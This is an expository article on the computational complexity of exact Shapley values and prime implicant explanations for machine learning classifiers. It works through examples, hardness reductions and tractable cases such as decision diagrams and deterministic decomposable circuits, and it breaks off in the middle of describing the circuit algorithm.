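# The computational complexity of Shapley values and prime implicant explanations for machine learning models

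## Feature attributions, minimal explanations and what makes them costly

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a class. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and employment and return "approve" or "decline". Many classifiers in use are too large for a person to follow from input to output, so the field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining their individual predictions. Most of these methods are heuristics, but Shapley values and prime implicant explanations have exact definitions. This means that a proposed explanation is either correct or incorrect, and that we can ask how much computation it takes to find a correct one. Shapley values give each input feature a numerical score for its share of the prediction. A prime implicant explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the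 other features take.

The time needed to compute a Shapley value or a prime implicant explanation depends heavily on the model. Fast exact methods exist for both on a single decision tree, given suitable assumptions about the data. For neural networks, every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### A classifier, an instance and a value function

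Let $f$ be a classifier with $n$ features, where each feature and the output is either 0 or 1. Both definitions extend to features with more values. The instance $x$ is the input whose prediction someone wants explained. A coalition $S$ is a set of features whose values count as known, while the remaining features count as missing. The word comes from game theory, where it means a group of players who cooperate.

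Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, use a small classifier that will do for both kinds of explanation. It sorts papers submitted to a conference by four features: whether the paper follows the guidelines, has a deep theoretical result, proposes a new framework and has nice applications. The classifier accepts a paper exactly when

guidelines AND (theory OR (framework AND applications)).

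The instance is a paper with the values 1, 0, 1, 1. It follows the guidelines and lacks a deep theoretical result, but it has a new framework and nice applications, so the classifier accepts it.

A value function $v$ gives each coalition a number. The usual choice is the classifier's expected output when only the features in the coalition are known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

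Here $X$ is a random input, and $X_S = x_S$ means that $X$ agrees with the instance on every feature in $S$. The expectation needs a probability distribution over inputs. (Other value functions fill in the missing features differently, which can change the difficulty of the whole computation.) Under the uniform distribution each feature is an independent fair coin. The classifier accepts 5 of the 16 possible papers, so with nothing known the value is 5/16. These are the values of all 16 coalitions:

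| Known among the other three features | Guidelines missing | Guidelines known |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/16 | 5/8 |
| theory | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| framework | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| applications | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| theory, framework | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| theory, applications | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| framework, applications | 1/2 | 1 |
| theory, framework, applications | 1/2 | 1 |

Knowing that the paper follows the guidelines doubles the chance of acceptance in every row. Knowing that it has no deep theoretical result usually lowers the chance, but makes no difference once the framework and the applications are both known.

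### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players who produced them. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised it in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, where the players are the feature values of the instance being explained.

Suppose the features of the instance become known one at a time, in some order. At each step the value function moves up or down, and the feature that has just joined gets the credit or the blame for the move. The Shapley value of feature $i$, also called its SHAP score, is its average credit over all $n!$ orders:

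$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big( v(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi^i) \Big)$$

where $S_\pi^i$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same coalition in front of $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the members of $S$ before $i$, and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the rest after it. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the other common form of the formula, a weighted sum over coalitions:

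$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \Big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big)$$

with $N$ for the set of all features.

A feature's credit depends on the order in which the features join, as two of the orders averaged in the example show. If the order is guidelines, theory, framework, applications, the value goes from 5/16 to 5/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and the credits are 5/16, −3/8, 1/4 and 1/2. If the order is framework, applications, theory, guidelines, the value goes from 5/16 to 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The missing theoretical result now gets a credit of 0 instead of −3/8, because the framework and the applications have already made up for it.

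In both orders the credits add up to 11/16. This has to happen in every order, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only the last value minus the first. The average over orders inherits the property:

$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The scores sum to the prediction minus the expected output, a property called efficiency. Shapley proved that his value is the only division with this property that also gives interchangeable players equal shares, gives nothing to a player who never changes the value of a coalition, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games.

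For the accepted paper, the scores are 23/64 for guidelines, −9/64 for theory, 15/64 for framework and 15/64 for applications. Arenas and colleagues compute them with an algorithm that never lists the coalitions. The scores sum to 44/64, or 11/16, as they should. Framework and applications score the same because they have the same role in the rule. The score for theory is negative because a paper without a deep result is, on average, less likely to be accepted.

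### Prime implicant explanations

An implicant of a logical formula is a conjunction of conditions, each fixing the value of one variable, that guarantees the formula is true. It is prime if dropping any of the conditions removes the guarantee. The philosopher W. V. Quine used prime implicants in the 1950s to find short equivalents of long formulas, a practical concern for designers of switching circuits.

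Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants as explanations by keeping only those that match a given instance. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same kind of explanation through abductive reasoning, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation, and applied it to neural networks.

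A set of features $S$ is a prime implicant explanation of the prediction $f(x)$ if it meets two conditions:

1. $f(z) = f(x)$ for every input $z$ with $z_S = x_S$.
2. No proper subset of $S$ satisfies condition 1.

The definition covers acceptances and rejections alike. For a rejection, the explanation is a prime implicant of the formula's negation.

This kind of explanation has several names. Shih and his co-authors called it a "PI-explanation", and Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed it a "sufficient reason". The line of work that began with Ignatiev's paper usually calls it an "abductive explanation". Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, notes that abductive explanations coincide with PI-explanations for Boolean classifiers, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) gives "abductive explanation" as another name for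 a sufficient reason.

The accepted paper has exactly one such explanation, which consists of its values for guidelines, framework and applications. With those three values fixed, the classifier accepts the paper whether or not it has a deep theoretical result. All three are needed because the classifier rejects any paper that breaks the guidelines, and rejects a paper without a deep theoretical result if it lacks either the framework or the applications.

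This explanation can also be read from the table of values. When the classifier outputs 1 on the instance and every input has positive probability, a coalition forces the prediction exactly when its value is 1. Only two coalitions in the table have value 1, and the smaller one is the explanation. A prime implicant explanation therefore depends only on which coalitions have value 1, whereas a Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences across the whole table.

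A decision can have several prime implicant explanations. Shih and colleagues describe a university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, first-time applicant, entrance exam and grade average. A student who is positive on all four is admitted, and that decision has three prime implicant explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, first-time status and the exam; and first-time status, the exam and grades. No feature can be removed from any of them, but only the first is a minimum explanation, meaning one with the fewest features. Decisions made by larger classifiers can have many more explanations. For one congressman's voting record on 16 issues, which a classifier labelled Republican, Shih and colleagues found 30, and the shortest contained nine votes.

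Darwiche and Hirth prove that at least one such explanation always exists. The set of all features satisfies condition 1, so either it or one of its subsets is minimal. If the classifier gives the same output on every input, the only explanation is the empty set.

### The cost of following the definitions

Computing the Shapley formula directly requires the values of all $2^n$ coalitions, and each value is itself an expectation. A coalition $S$ leaves $n-|S|$ features free, so under the uniform distribution its value is an average over $2^{n-|S|}$ inputs. Across all coalitions there are $3^n$ terms, since each feature is either known, missing and set to 0, or missing and set to 1.

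Searching for prime implicant explanations directly from the definition also takes exponential time. There are $2^n$ candidate sets, and testing condition 1 for a set $S$ means checking all $2^{n-|S|}$ inputs that agree with the instance on $S$.

| Features | Coalitions or candidate sets ($2^n$) | Inputs to examine across all of them ($3^n$) | Orders ($n!$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 24 |
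| 30 | 1.07 billion | 2.06 × 10¹⁴ | 2.65 × 10³² |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 5.15 × 10⁴⁷ | 9.33 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

A computer that examines a billion inputs per second would need about 57 hours for 30 features. For 100 features, just listing the coalitions at that speed would take about 40 trillion years.

Evaluating the classifier once on each input and storing the results reduces the number of evaluations from $3^n$ to $2^n$. An exact method that only queries the classifier for outputs cannot, in general, use fewer. If it skips even one input, flipping the classifier's output on that input changes the expected output by $1/2^n$, and by the efficiency property at least one Shapley value changes too. The same flip can break a claim that some set of features forces the prediction. An exact method that avoids exponential time must therefore use the way the classifier is built, and computational complexity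 theory is the tool for working out which kinds of classifier allow this.

### Complexity classes in plain words

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with input size. For an explanation problem, the input is the model's description and the instance, so its size depends on the number of nodes in a tree or weights in a network, as well as the number of features.

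**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the input size. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

**NP** is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the formula true. Such an assignment is the proof. The corresponding question about a classifier is whether it ever predicts a given class. Marques-Silva shows that the complexity of this question depends on the model. For a decision tree, it is in P, because one can find a leaf with that class and trace the path back to the root. For a random forest, in which many trees vote, it is NP-complete, meaning that it is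 in NP and as hard as any problem in NP.

**coNP**, the counterpart of NP, is the class of problems in which every no answer has a short proof. Deciding whether a given set of features forces the prediction is in coNP, because a single counterexample proves that it does not. In the running example, the paper with values 1, 0, 1, 0 proves that guidelines and framework do not force the prediction. When a set does force the prediction, there may be no comparably short proof.

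**The second level**, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all inputs, something holds?" An example is whether some set of at most $k$ features forces the prediction. The set itself is no longer a quickly checkable proof, because checking that it forces the prediction is already a coNP question. This is why finding a smallest explanation is generally harder than finding one from which no feature can be removed.

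**#P** (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. For example, an OR of ANDs is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the ANDs contains no contradiction, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-hard, because one assignment can satisfy several ANDs and adding up the counts for each AND would count it more than once. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm that could get exact counts in a single step could solve every problem on the second level and all the levels above it. The Shapley formula involves counting because the value of the empty coalition under the uniform distribution is the number of accepted inputs divided by $2^n$, which gave the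 5/16 in the example.

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction. Reducing problem A to problem B means showing how to solve A quickly using a hypothetical procedure for B. This procedure is called an oracle, and each use of it, an oracle call, counts as a single step. If A is known to be hard, B must be hard too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and #P-hard if every problem in #P does.

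*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) points to a short reduction showing that finding even one prime implicant explanation is NP-hard if the classifier can be an arbitrary propositional formula. The reduction decides whether a formula is true under every assignment, a coNP-complete problem, with at most one call to an oracle that finds such explanations. It first evaluates the formula on an arbitrary assignment. If the result is false, the answer is no. If the result is true, it treats the formula as the classifier and the assignment as the instance, and queries the oracle for one prime implicant explanation. If the explanation is the empty set, no variable matters, so the formula is always true. Any other explanation means that some assignment makes the formula false. The same method solves SAT, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when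 its negation is not always true.

The number of oracle calls also measures how much computation an algorithm needs. A procedure that makes one call per feature is practical whenever a good solver can replace the oracle.

### What a hardness result means for a particular model

Hardness results of this kind rule out polynomial-time algorithms only on the assumption that P differs from NP, or that some #P problems have no polynomial-time solution, which Arenas and colleagues describe as widely believed. Under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm gives the correct answer for every model in the class, but an algorithm could still be fast on most of them, or on all the ones people train. The results don't apply to a single model of fixed size, because running time has no growth rate when the size is fixed. For example, the conference classifier is an instance of a problem that is hard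 in general, but a table with 16 entries is enough to solve it.

A good deal of evidence suggests that worst-case complexity can be a poor guide to how hard a problem is in practice. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet according to Marques-Silva, modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. He concludes that such problems may be intractable in theory, but that in practice this is "hardly ever the case".

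The difference between the first and second levels of the polynomial hierarchy probably matters in practice, at least for explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues trained neural networks that were tiny by current standards, each with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and used an optimisation solver on a laptop as the oracle. On a medical dataset with 32 features, and so more than four billion candidate sets, finding one prime implicant explanation took 0.85 seconds on average. Their search for minimum explanations on the same dataset could not get through all the rows in half an hour.

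Unless the underlying assumption is false, a hardness result rules out any method that is simultaneously exact, fast and general. Hardness also carries over to richer classes of model, so a problem that is hard for an OR of ANDs is hard for any class of models that can express such formulas compactly.

Changing how the model is written down can help, because running time is measured against the size of the description. Shih and colleagues convert Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one feature at a time. Counting the accepted inputs then takes time proportional to the size of the graph. But they also prove that the conversion is NP-hard, even for the simplest of these classifiers, so in the worst case the conversion becomes the hard step. The worst case did not arise for the congressional voting classifier, whose 65,536 possible inputs fitted into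 a diagram of 630 nodes.

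## Exact Shapley values and the problem of counting

The four scores of the accepted conference paper sum to 11/16. By the efficiency property, that is the prediction, 1, minus the share of papers that the classifier accepts, 5/16. Anyone who has the scores can therefore work out how many papers the classifier accepts. Arenas and colleagues state this as an identity that holds under the uniform distribution for every classifier $M$ with $n$ binary features and every instance $e$:

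$$\#\mathrm{SAT}(M) = 2^n \Big( M(e) - \sum_{i} \phi_i \Big)$$

Here $\#\mathrm{SAT}(M)$ is the number of inputs that $M$ accepts. For the conference classifier, the right-hand side is 16 × (1 − 11/16) = 5.

The identity reduces counting to computing Shapley values. With an oracle for Shapley values, we can count the accepted inputs using $n$ oracle calls, one evaluation of the classifier and a little arithmetic. So if counting is #P-hard for a class of classifiers, computing Shapley values is #P-hard for that class too.

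Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*, gives the example of monotone 2CNF formulas. These are ANDs of clauses, where each clause is an OR of at most two variables and nothing is negated. Setting every variable to 1 satisfies any such formula, but counting all the satisfying assignments is #P-hard. A small member of the class is

($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$).

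The classifier accepts the instance 1, 0, 1, whose scores are 7/24, −5/24 and 7/24. They sum to 3/8, and 8 × (1 − 3/8) = 5, which is the number of satisfying assignments. It rejects the instance 1, 0, 0, whose scores sum to −5/8, and 8 × (0 + 5/8) is again 5. Since we can compute the count from the scores of any instance, the problem stays hard even if we only want to explain one convenient instance, such as all zeros.

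### From expected values back to Shapley values

The counting identity gives only a lower bound on the difficulty of computing Shapley values. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that computing them isn't much harder than counting when the features are independent, even though the Shapley formula contains a separate expected value for each of the $2^n$ coalitions. For any function $F$, an oracle for the expected value of $F$ under product distributions is enough to compute its Shapley values in polynomial time.

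A Boolean classifier's expected value under a product distribution is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs it accepts. Computing this sum is called weighted model counting. Researchers have studied this problem for decades, so the theorem makes many existing results applicable to Shapley values.

The proof starts with binary features. Suppose we want the score of feature 0, and there are $n$ other features. To simplify the notation, we rename the feature values so that every feature of the instance equals 1. Let $p_j$ be the probability that feature $j$ equals 1.

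The weight of a coalition in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so we can group the coalitions by size. For each size $k$ from 0 to $n$, we need just one number, the total change that feature 0 makes across all coalitions of size $k$.

**Remove feature 0.** Let $F_1$ and $F_0$ be the function $F$ with feature 0 fixed to 1 and to 0. When feature 0 is known, the value of a coalition is the expected value of $F_1$. When it is missing, the value is a mixture, with weight $p_0$ on $F_1$ and weight $1-p_0$ on $F_0$. Subtracting the mixture from $F_1$ leaves $1-p_0$ times the gap between $F_1$ and $F_0$, so

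$$\phi_0 = (1-p_0)\sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\,\big(v_k(F_1) - v_k(F_0)\big)$$

where $v_k(G)$ is the sum of the expected values of $G$ over all coalitions of size $k$:

$$v_k(G) = \sum_{|S|=k} \mathbb{E}\,[\,G(X) \mid X_S = 1\,]$$

The oracle for $F$ also works for $F_1$ and $F_0$, because we can set $p_0$ to 1 or to 0.

**Shift the probabilities.** Each $v_k$ is still a sum over a number of coalitions that can be exponential. To avoid listing them, pick a number $z > 0$ and replace every $p_j$ with

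$$\frac{p_j + z}{1 + z}.$$

Writing $\mathbb{E}_z$ for the expected value under the new probabilities, we have

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k\, v_k(G) = (1+z)^n\, \mathbb{E}_z[G].$$

Van den Broeck and colleagues derive this identity by algebra, but it also has a simple interpretation. Suppose we toss a biased coin for each feature, with probability $z/(1+z)$ of heads. If the coin lands heads, we set the feature to 1, its value in the instance; otherwise, we draw it from its original distribution. The feature then equals 1 with probability $z/(1+z) + p_j/(1+z)$, which is the shifted probability. The features whose coins land heads form a random coalition, and each coalition of size $k$ has probability $z^k/(1+z)^n$. The expected value $\mathbb{E}_z[G]$ is therefore a weighted average over all $2^n$ coalitions, and a single oracle call computes it.

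**Solving for the unknowns.** The left-hand side of the identity is a polynomial in $z$ of degree $n$, and its coefficients are the unknowns $v_0, \dots, v_n$. We choose $n+1$ different values of $z$ and call the oracle once for each, which gives $n+1$ linear equations in these unknowns. The equation for a given $z$ has the coefficients $1, z, z^2, \dots, z^n$, so the equations form a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible because the values of $z$ all differ. Doing this for both $F_1$ and $F_0$ takes $2(n+1)$ oracle calls, plus time proportional to $n^3$ to solve the equations.

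The AND of two fair features is small enough to check by hand. With nothing known its expected value is 1/4, so $v_0 = 1/4$. With one feature known to be 1 it is 1/2, and there are two such coalitions, so $v_1 = 1$. With both known it is 1, so $v_2 = 1$. The method finds the same numbers from three expected values:

| $z$ | Shifted probability | $\mathbb{E}_z$ | $(1+z)^2\,\mathbb{E}_z$ | Equation |
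|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 9/4 | $v_0 + v_1 + v_2 = 9/4$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 25/36 | 25/4 | $v_0 + 2v_1 + 4v_2 = 25/4$ |
| 3 | 7/8 | 49/64 | 49/4 | $v_0 + 3v_1 + 9v_2 = 49/4$ |

Subtracting neighbouring equations gives $v_1 + 3v_2 = 4$ and $v_1 + 5v_2 = 6$, so $v_2 = 1$, $v_1 = 1$ and $v_0 = 1/4$.

These numbers also give the Shapley value of a feature in the AND of three fair features, for the instance with all ones. Fixing one feature to 1 leaves the AND of the other two, and fixing it to 0 leaves a function that is always 0. The feature's score is then ½ × (⅓ × ¼ + ⅙ × 1 + ⅓ × 1) = 7/24. By symmetry all three features have this score, and the scores sum to 7/8, the prediction of 1 minus the expected output of 1/8.

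Features with more than two values need only one extra step. Van den Broeck and colleagues replace each feature with a binary one that records whether the original matches the instance, and average over the values that don't match. This works because the value of a coalition depends on whether each known feature matches the instance.

Even when we want scores under the uniform distribution, the theorem's proof calls the oracle with biased probabilities. A procedure that can only count accepted inputs, weighting them all equally, therefore isn't enough for this proof.

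### Models on either side of the line

Under product distributions, then, a model's Shapley values are tractable exactly when its expected output is. Van den Broeck and colleagues examine the common models, including formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are ANDs of ORs, and disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs.

| Model | Shapley values | How the expected output behaves |
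|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial | Replace each feature with its mean |
| Decision and regression trees | Polynomial | Add up the leaf values, each times the probability of reaching that leaf |
| Ensembles that add or average the outputs of trees | Polynomial | Add or average the expected outputs of the trees |
| Factorization machines (linear regression plus products of features) | Polynomial | The mean of a product of independent features is the product of their means |
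| CNF formulas of bounded treewidth | Polynomial | Convert the formula into a decision diagram and count there |
| Logistic regression | #P-hard | Reduction from number partitioning |
| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | #P-hard | A single neuron is already a logistic regression |
| Naive Bayes classifiers | #P-hard | Their output probabilities have the same form as those of logistic regression |
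| CNF and DNF formulas in general | #P-hard | Counting is hard even for monotone formulas with two variables per clause |

Treewidth measures how far the graph of interactions between variables is from being a tree, so bounding it keeps the interactions simple. Exact Shapley values can also be computed in polynomial time for decision diagrams and for a larger family of circuits, for which Arenas and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no oracle.

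The polynomial results hold for every product distribution. Logistic regression and the formulas are hard even under the uniform distribution, so assuming independent features doesn't make every model tractable. Van den Broeck and colleagues also show that the models in the upper half of the table can become hard once features depend on one another.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with independent features, computing exact Shapley values takes polynomial time for tree ensembles used for regression but is #P-hard for ensembles that classify by voting. Voting applies a threshold to the sum of the trees' outputs, and applying that threshold to the expected sum does not generally give the expected vote.

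Marzouk and colleagues also prove that computing Shapley values is NP-hard for recurrent neural networks with ReLU activations, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. The proof uses the efficiency property again, but only to check whether the number of accepted sequences of a given length is zero, which it is if the scores sum to exactly the prediction. They show that this check is NP-hard by reducing from the closest string problem, which is to decide whether some string differs from each of several given strings in at most $k$ positions.

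### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression and logistic regression both start from a weighted sum of the features, $w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Linear regression outputs the sum itself. Logistic regression passes it through the function

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

to turn it into a probability.

For linear regression, the Shapley values have a closed form. When feature $i$ becomes known, its actual value $x_i$ replaces its mean $p_i$ in the sum, so the value function changes by $w_i(x_i - p_i)$. This change is the same in every order in which the features can become known, so it is the Shapley value of feature $i$.

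The shortcut fails for logistic regression because $\sigma$ is not linear. The expected output depends on the whole distribution of the weighted sum, and with $n$ binary features the sum can take $2^n$ different values. That many values doesn't by itself prove that the problem is hard, since an efficient method might still exist, but Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that such a method would also solve a known #P-hard problem.

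That problem is the counting version of number partitioning. Given natural numbers $k_1, \dots, k_n$ with total $2c$, count the subsets that sum to exactly $c$, and so split the numbers into two halves of equal sum. To solve it with an oracle for the expected output of logistic regression, choose a large number $m$ and set the weights to

$$w_i = m k_i, \qquad w_0 = -mc - \frac{m}{2}.$$

Each input now represents a subset, with $x_i = 1$ when $k_i$ is in the subset. If the subset's total is $s$, the weighted sum is $m(s - c - \tfrac{1}{2})$. When $s \le c$, the weighted sum is at most $-m/2$ and the output is close to 0. When $s \ge c+1$, the weighted sum is at least $m/2$ and the output is close to 1.

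Next, pair each subset with its complement. If a subset sums to $c$, so does its complement, and both outputs are close to 0. Otherwise exactly one of the two sums to more than $c$, and the two outputs add up to about 1. With $P$ for the number of subsets that sum to $c$, all the outputs together come to about $(2^n - P)/2$. This total is also $2^n$ times the expected output $E$, so

$$P \approx 2^n - 2^{n+1} E.$$

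With $m$ large enough, the error is less than 1, and rounding gives $P$ exactly. Setting $m = 2(n+4)$ is enough, so the weights are only slightly longer to write down than the original numbers.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the target $c$ is 3. Three of the eight subsets have a total above 3, so $E$ is close to 3/8 and $P$ is 8 − 16 × 3/8 = 2. The two subsets that total 3 are {3} and {1, 2}.

Computing Shapley values for the probability output of the same logistic regression is #P-hard, but computing them for its log-odds is easy. The log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other, are the weighted sum itself, so the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - p_i)$. These values explain a different output, so they can't simply replace the Shapley values for the probability.

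The reduction also requires an extremely precise value of $E$, because changing $E$ by $1/2^{n+1}$ changes the computed count by one. The proof therefore rules out a fast algorithm for exact scores, but not one for scores that are correct to three decimal places.

### Thresholds and the size of the weights

A linear threshold classifier outputs a class instead of a probability. It accepts an input when the weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold $t$. Counting its accepted inputs is a form of the knapsack counting problem, the problem of counting the selections of items that fit within a weight limit. If the weights are positive integers, the selections that fit within the limit $t-1$ are exactly the inputs the classifier rejects.

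The partitioning example shows why this is #P-hard. With its numbers 1, 2 and 3 as weights, the classifier accepts five inputs at threshold 3 and three at threshold 4. The difference, 2, is again the number of subsets that sum to exactly 3. Two counts therefore solve the partitioning problem, and by the counting identity, computing Shapley values for linear threshold classifiers is also #P-hard.

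For both kinds of classifier, the hardness comes from weights with many digits. Suppose there are 100 binary features and all the weights are multiples of 0.01 between −1 and 1. The weighted sum, leaving out the constant term, then has at most 20,001 possible values. We can process the features one at a time, tracking the probability of each possible running total, which takes about two million updates instead of $2^{100}$ evaluations. The final distribution gives the expected output, whether the model applies a threshold or the logistic function. By the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues, we can then compute an exact Shapley value from about 200 such calculations. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the number of possible totals can double with every binary digit added to the weights.

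### Earlier games and later databases

Game theorists knew long before SHAP that Shapley values could be hard to compute. Arenas and colleagues cite #P-hardness results by Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern from 1992 and by Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou from 1994. The games Deng and Papadimitriou studied included weighted majority games, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition has value 1 if its votes reach a quota. *Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) studies matching games, in which the players are the vertices of a graph and a coalition's value is the largest total weight of edges that pair up its members. Computing Shapley values for these games is #P-complete even when all edges have equal weight.

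In both of these games, the value of a single coalition is easy to compute, since adding up votes is simple and fast algorithms for matching have existed since the 1960s. The Shapley value is hard to compute because it averages over exponentially many coalitions. With expected outputs and independent features, the shifted probabilities reduce this averaging to a linear number of oracle calls, and the difficulty lies in computing the expected output.

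Databases are an intermediate case. The players are rows, and the Shapley value measures how much each row contributes to the answer to a yes-or-no query. A coalition's value is the answer when the database contains only that coalition's rows. If $F$ is the Boolean function that gives the answer for each set of rows, a missing row is a 0 in the input to $F$. This matches baseline SHAP, with all ones as the instance and all zeros as the reference input.

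Neither half of the earlier argument works for this value function. By efficiency, the scores sum to $F(1,\dots,1) - F(0,\dots,0)$, which contains no information about the number of satisfying assignments. Nor can we shift the probabilities, because there are none. Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023), in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, found a substitute for the shift. They replace every variable in $F$ with an OR of $\ell$ new variables. Such an OR is true in $2^\ell - 1$ ways and false in only one, so a satisfying assignment with $k$ true variables turns into $(2^\ell-1)^k$ satisfying assignments of the new function $F^{(\ell)}$. With $\#_kF$ for the number of satisfying assignments of $F$ that have exactly $k$ true variables,

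$$\#F^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} (2^\ell - 1)^k\, \#_k F.$$

The number $2^\ell - 1$ now replaces $z$, and counting satisfying assignments for $n+1$ values of $\ell$ gives another Vandermonde system. For example, the function $X_1$ AND ($X_2$ OR NOT $X_3$) has one satisfying assignment each with one, two and three true variables. Replacing every variable with an OR of two new variables raises the count from 3 to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39.

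A short formula gives the Shapley values from the counts for each $k$. The same substitution also lets us compute the counts from the Shapley values. Kara and colleagues conclude that the two problems are equally hard, up to polynomial time, for any class of functions closed under the substitution.

For databases, this gives a simple proof of a known result about which queries are hard. The smallest hard query checks whether a third table links some row $x$ in one table to some row $y$ in another. Its Boolean function is an OR of pairs, $X_i$ AND $Y_j$, and counting the satisfying assignments of such functions is #P-hard. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) extends the classification to queries that return numbers, such as a minimum, a maximum or a count of distinct values.

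## An exact algorithm for decision diagrams and other tractable circuits

A Boolean circuit passes the feature values up through AND, OR and NOT gates to a single output gate. Suppose the features are independent and we want the probability that the circuit outputs 1, which is its expected output. We can work upwards from the features, adding probabilities at OR gates and multiplying them at AND gates, but only if the inputs of each OR gate are never true together and the inputs of each AND gate are independent. For circuits that meet both conditions, Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet found an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values by the same kind of upward pass.

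### Determinism and decomposability

An OR gate is deterministic if no instance makes two of its inputs true at once. In the conference classifier, the gate

theory OR (framework AND applications)

is not deterministic, because a paper can have all three. Under the uniform distribution, adding the probabilities gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, but the gate is true for only 5/8 of papers. We can repair it by writing

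theory OR (NOT theory AND framework AND applications).

The two sides now require opposite values of theory, and the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

An AND gate is decomposable if no feature appears below more than one of its inputs. The top gate of ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) is not decomposable because $x_2$ appears below both inputs. Multiplying the inputs' probabilities gives 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, but the correct probability is again 5/8. The AND gate that joins guidelines to the rest of the conference classifier is decomposable, so multiplying gives the correct probability, 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16.

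A circuit has each property if all its gates of the relevant kind do. Arenas and colleagues write the conference classifier as

guidelines AND (theory OR (NOT theory AND framework AND applications)),

which has both. Its only OR gate is the repaired one, and its AND gates all join parts with different features. The original rule computes the same function but lacks determinism, so these properties depend on how a classifier is written as well as on what it computes.

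Several familiar models are special cases:

| Model | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Binary decision tree | Each node tests one feature, no path tests a feature twice, and branches never rejoin |
| Free binary decision diagram (FBDD) | As in a tree, but branches may rejoin |
| Ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) | An FBDD in which every path tests the features in the same order |
| Deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF) | A deterministic and decomposable circuit in which NOT applies only to features |

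To turn a tree or diagram into a circuit, we start at the leaves, which become constants. A node that tests $x$ and leads to subcircuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ becomes

(NOT $x$ AND $C_0$) OR ($x$ AND $C_1$).

The OR is deterministic because its two sides require opposite values of $x$. The ANDs are decomposable because no path tests $x$ again further down. The translation takes linear time, so an algorithm for these circuits works for all four models. It also works for functions that would be impractical to write as trees or diagrams, because a deterministic and decomposable circuit can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent FBDD.

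### One list of numbers per gate

In *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020), Arenas and colleagues first proved that Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time on these circuits for the uniform distribution. They later extended the proof to all product distributions. The result also follows from Van den Broeck and colleagues' oracle-based theorem, but the direct algorithm doesn't need repeated oracle calls or a system of equations.

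Let $g$ be a gate with $m$ features below it. For each size $\ell$ from 0 to $m$, the algorithm computes

$$\alpha_g^\ell = \sum_{|S|=\ell} \mathbb{E}\,[\,g(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,],$$

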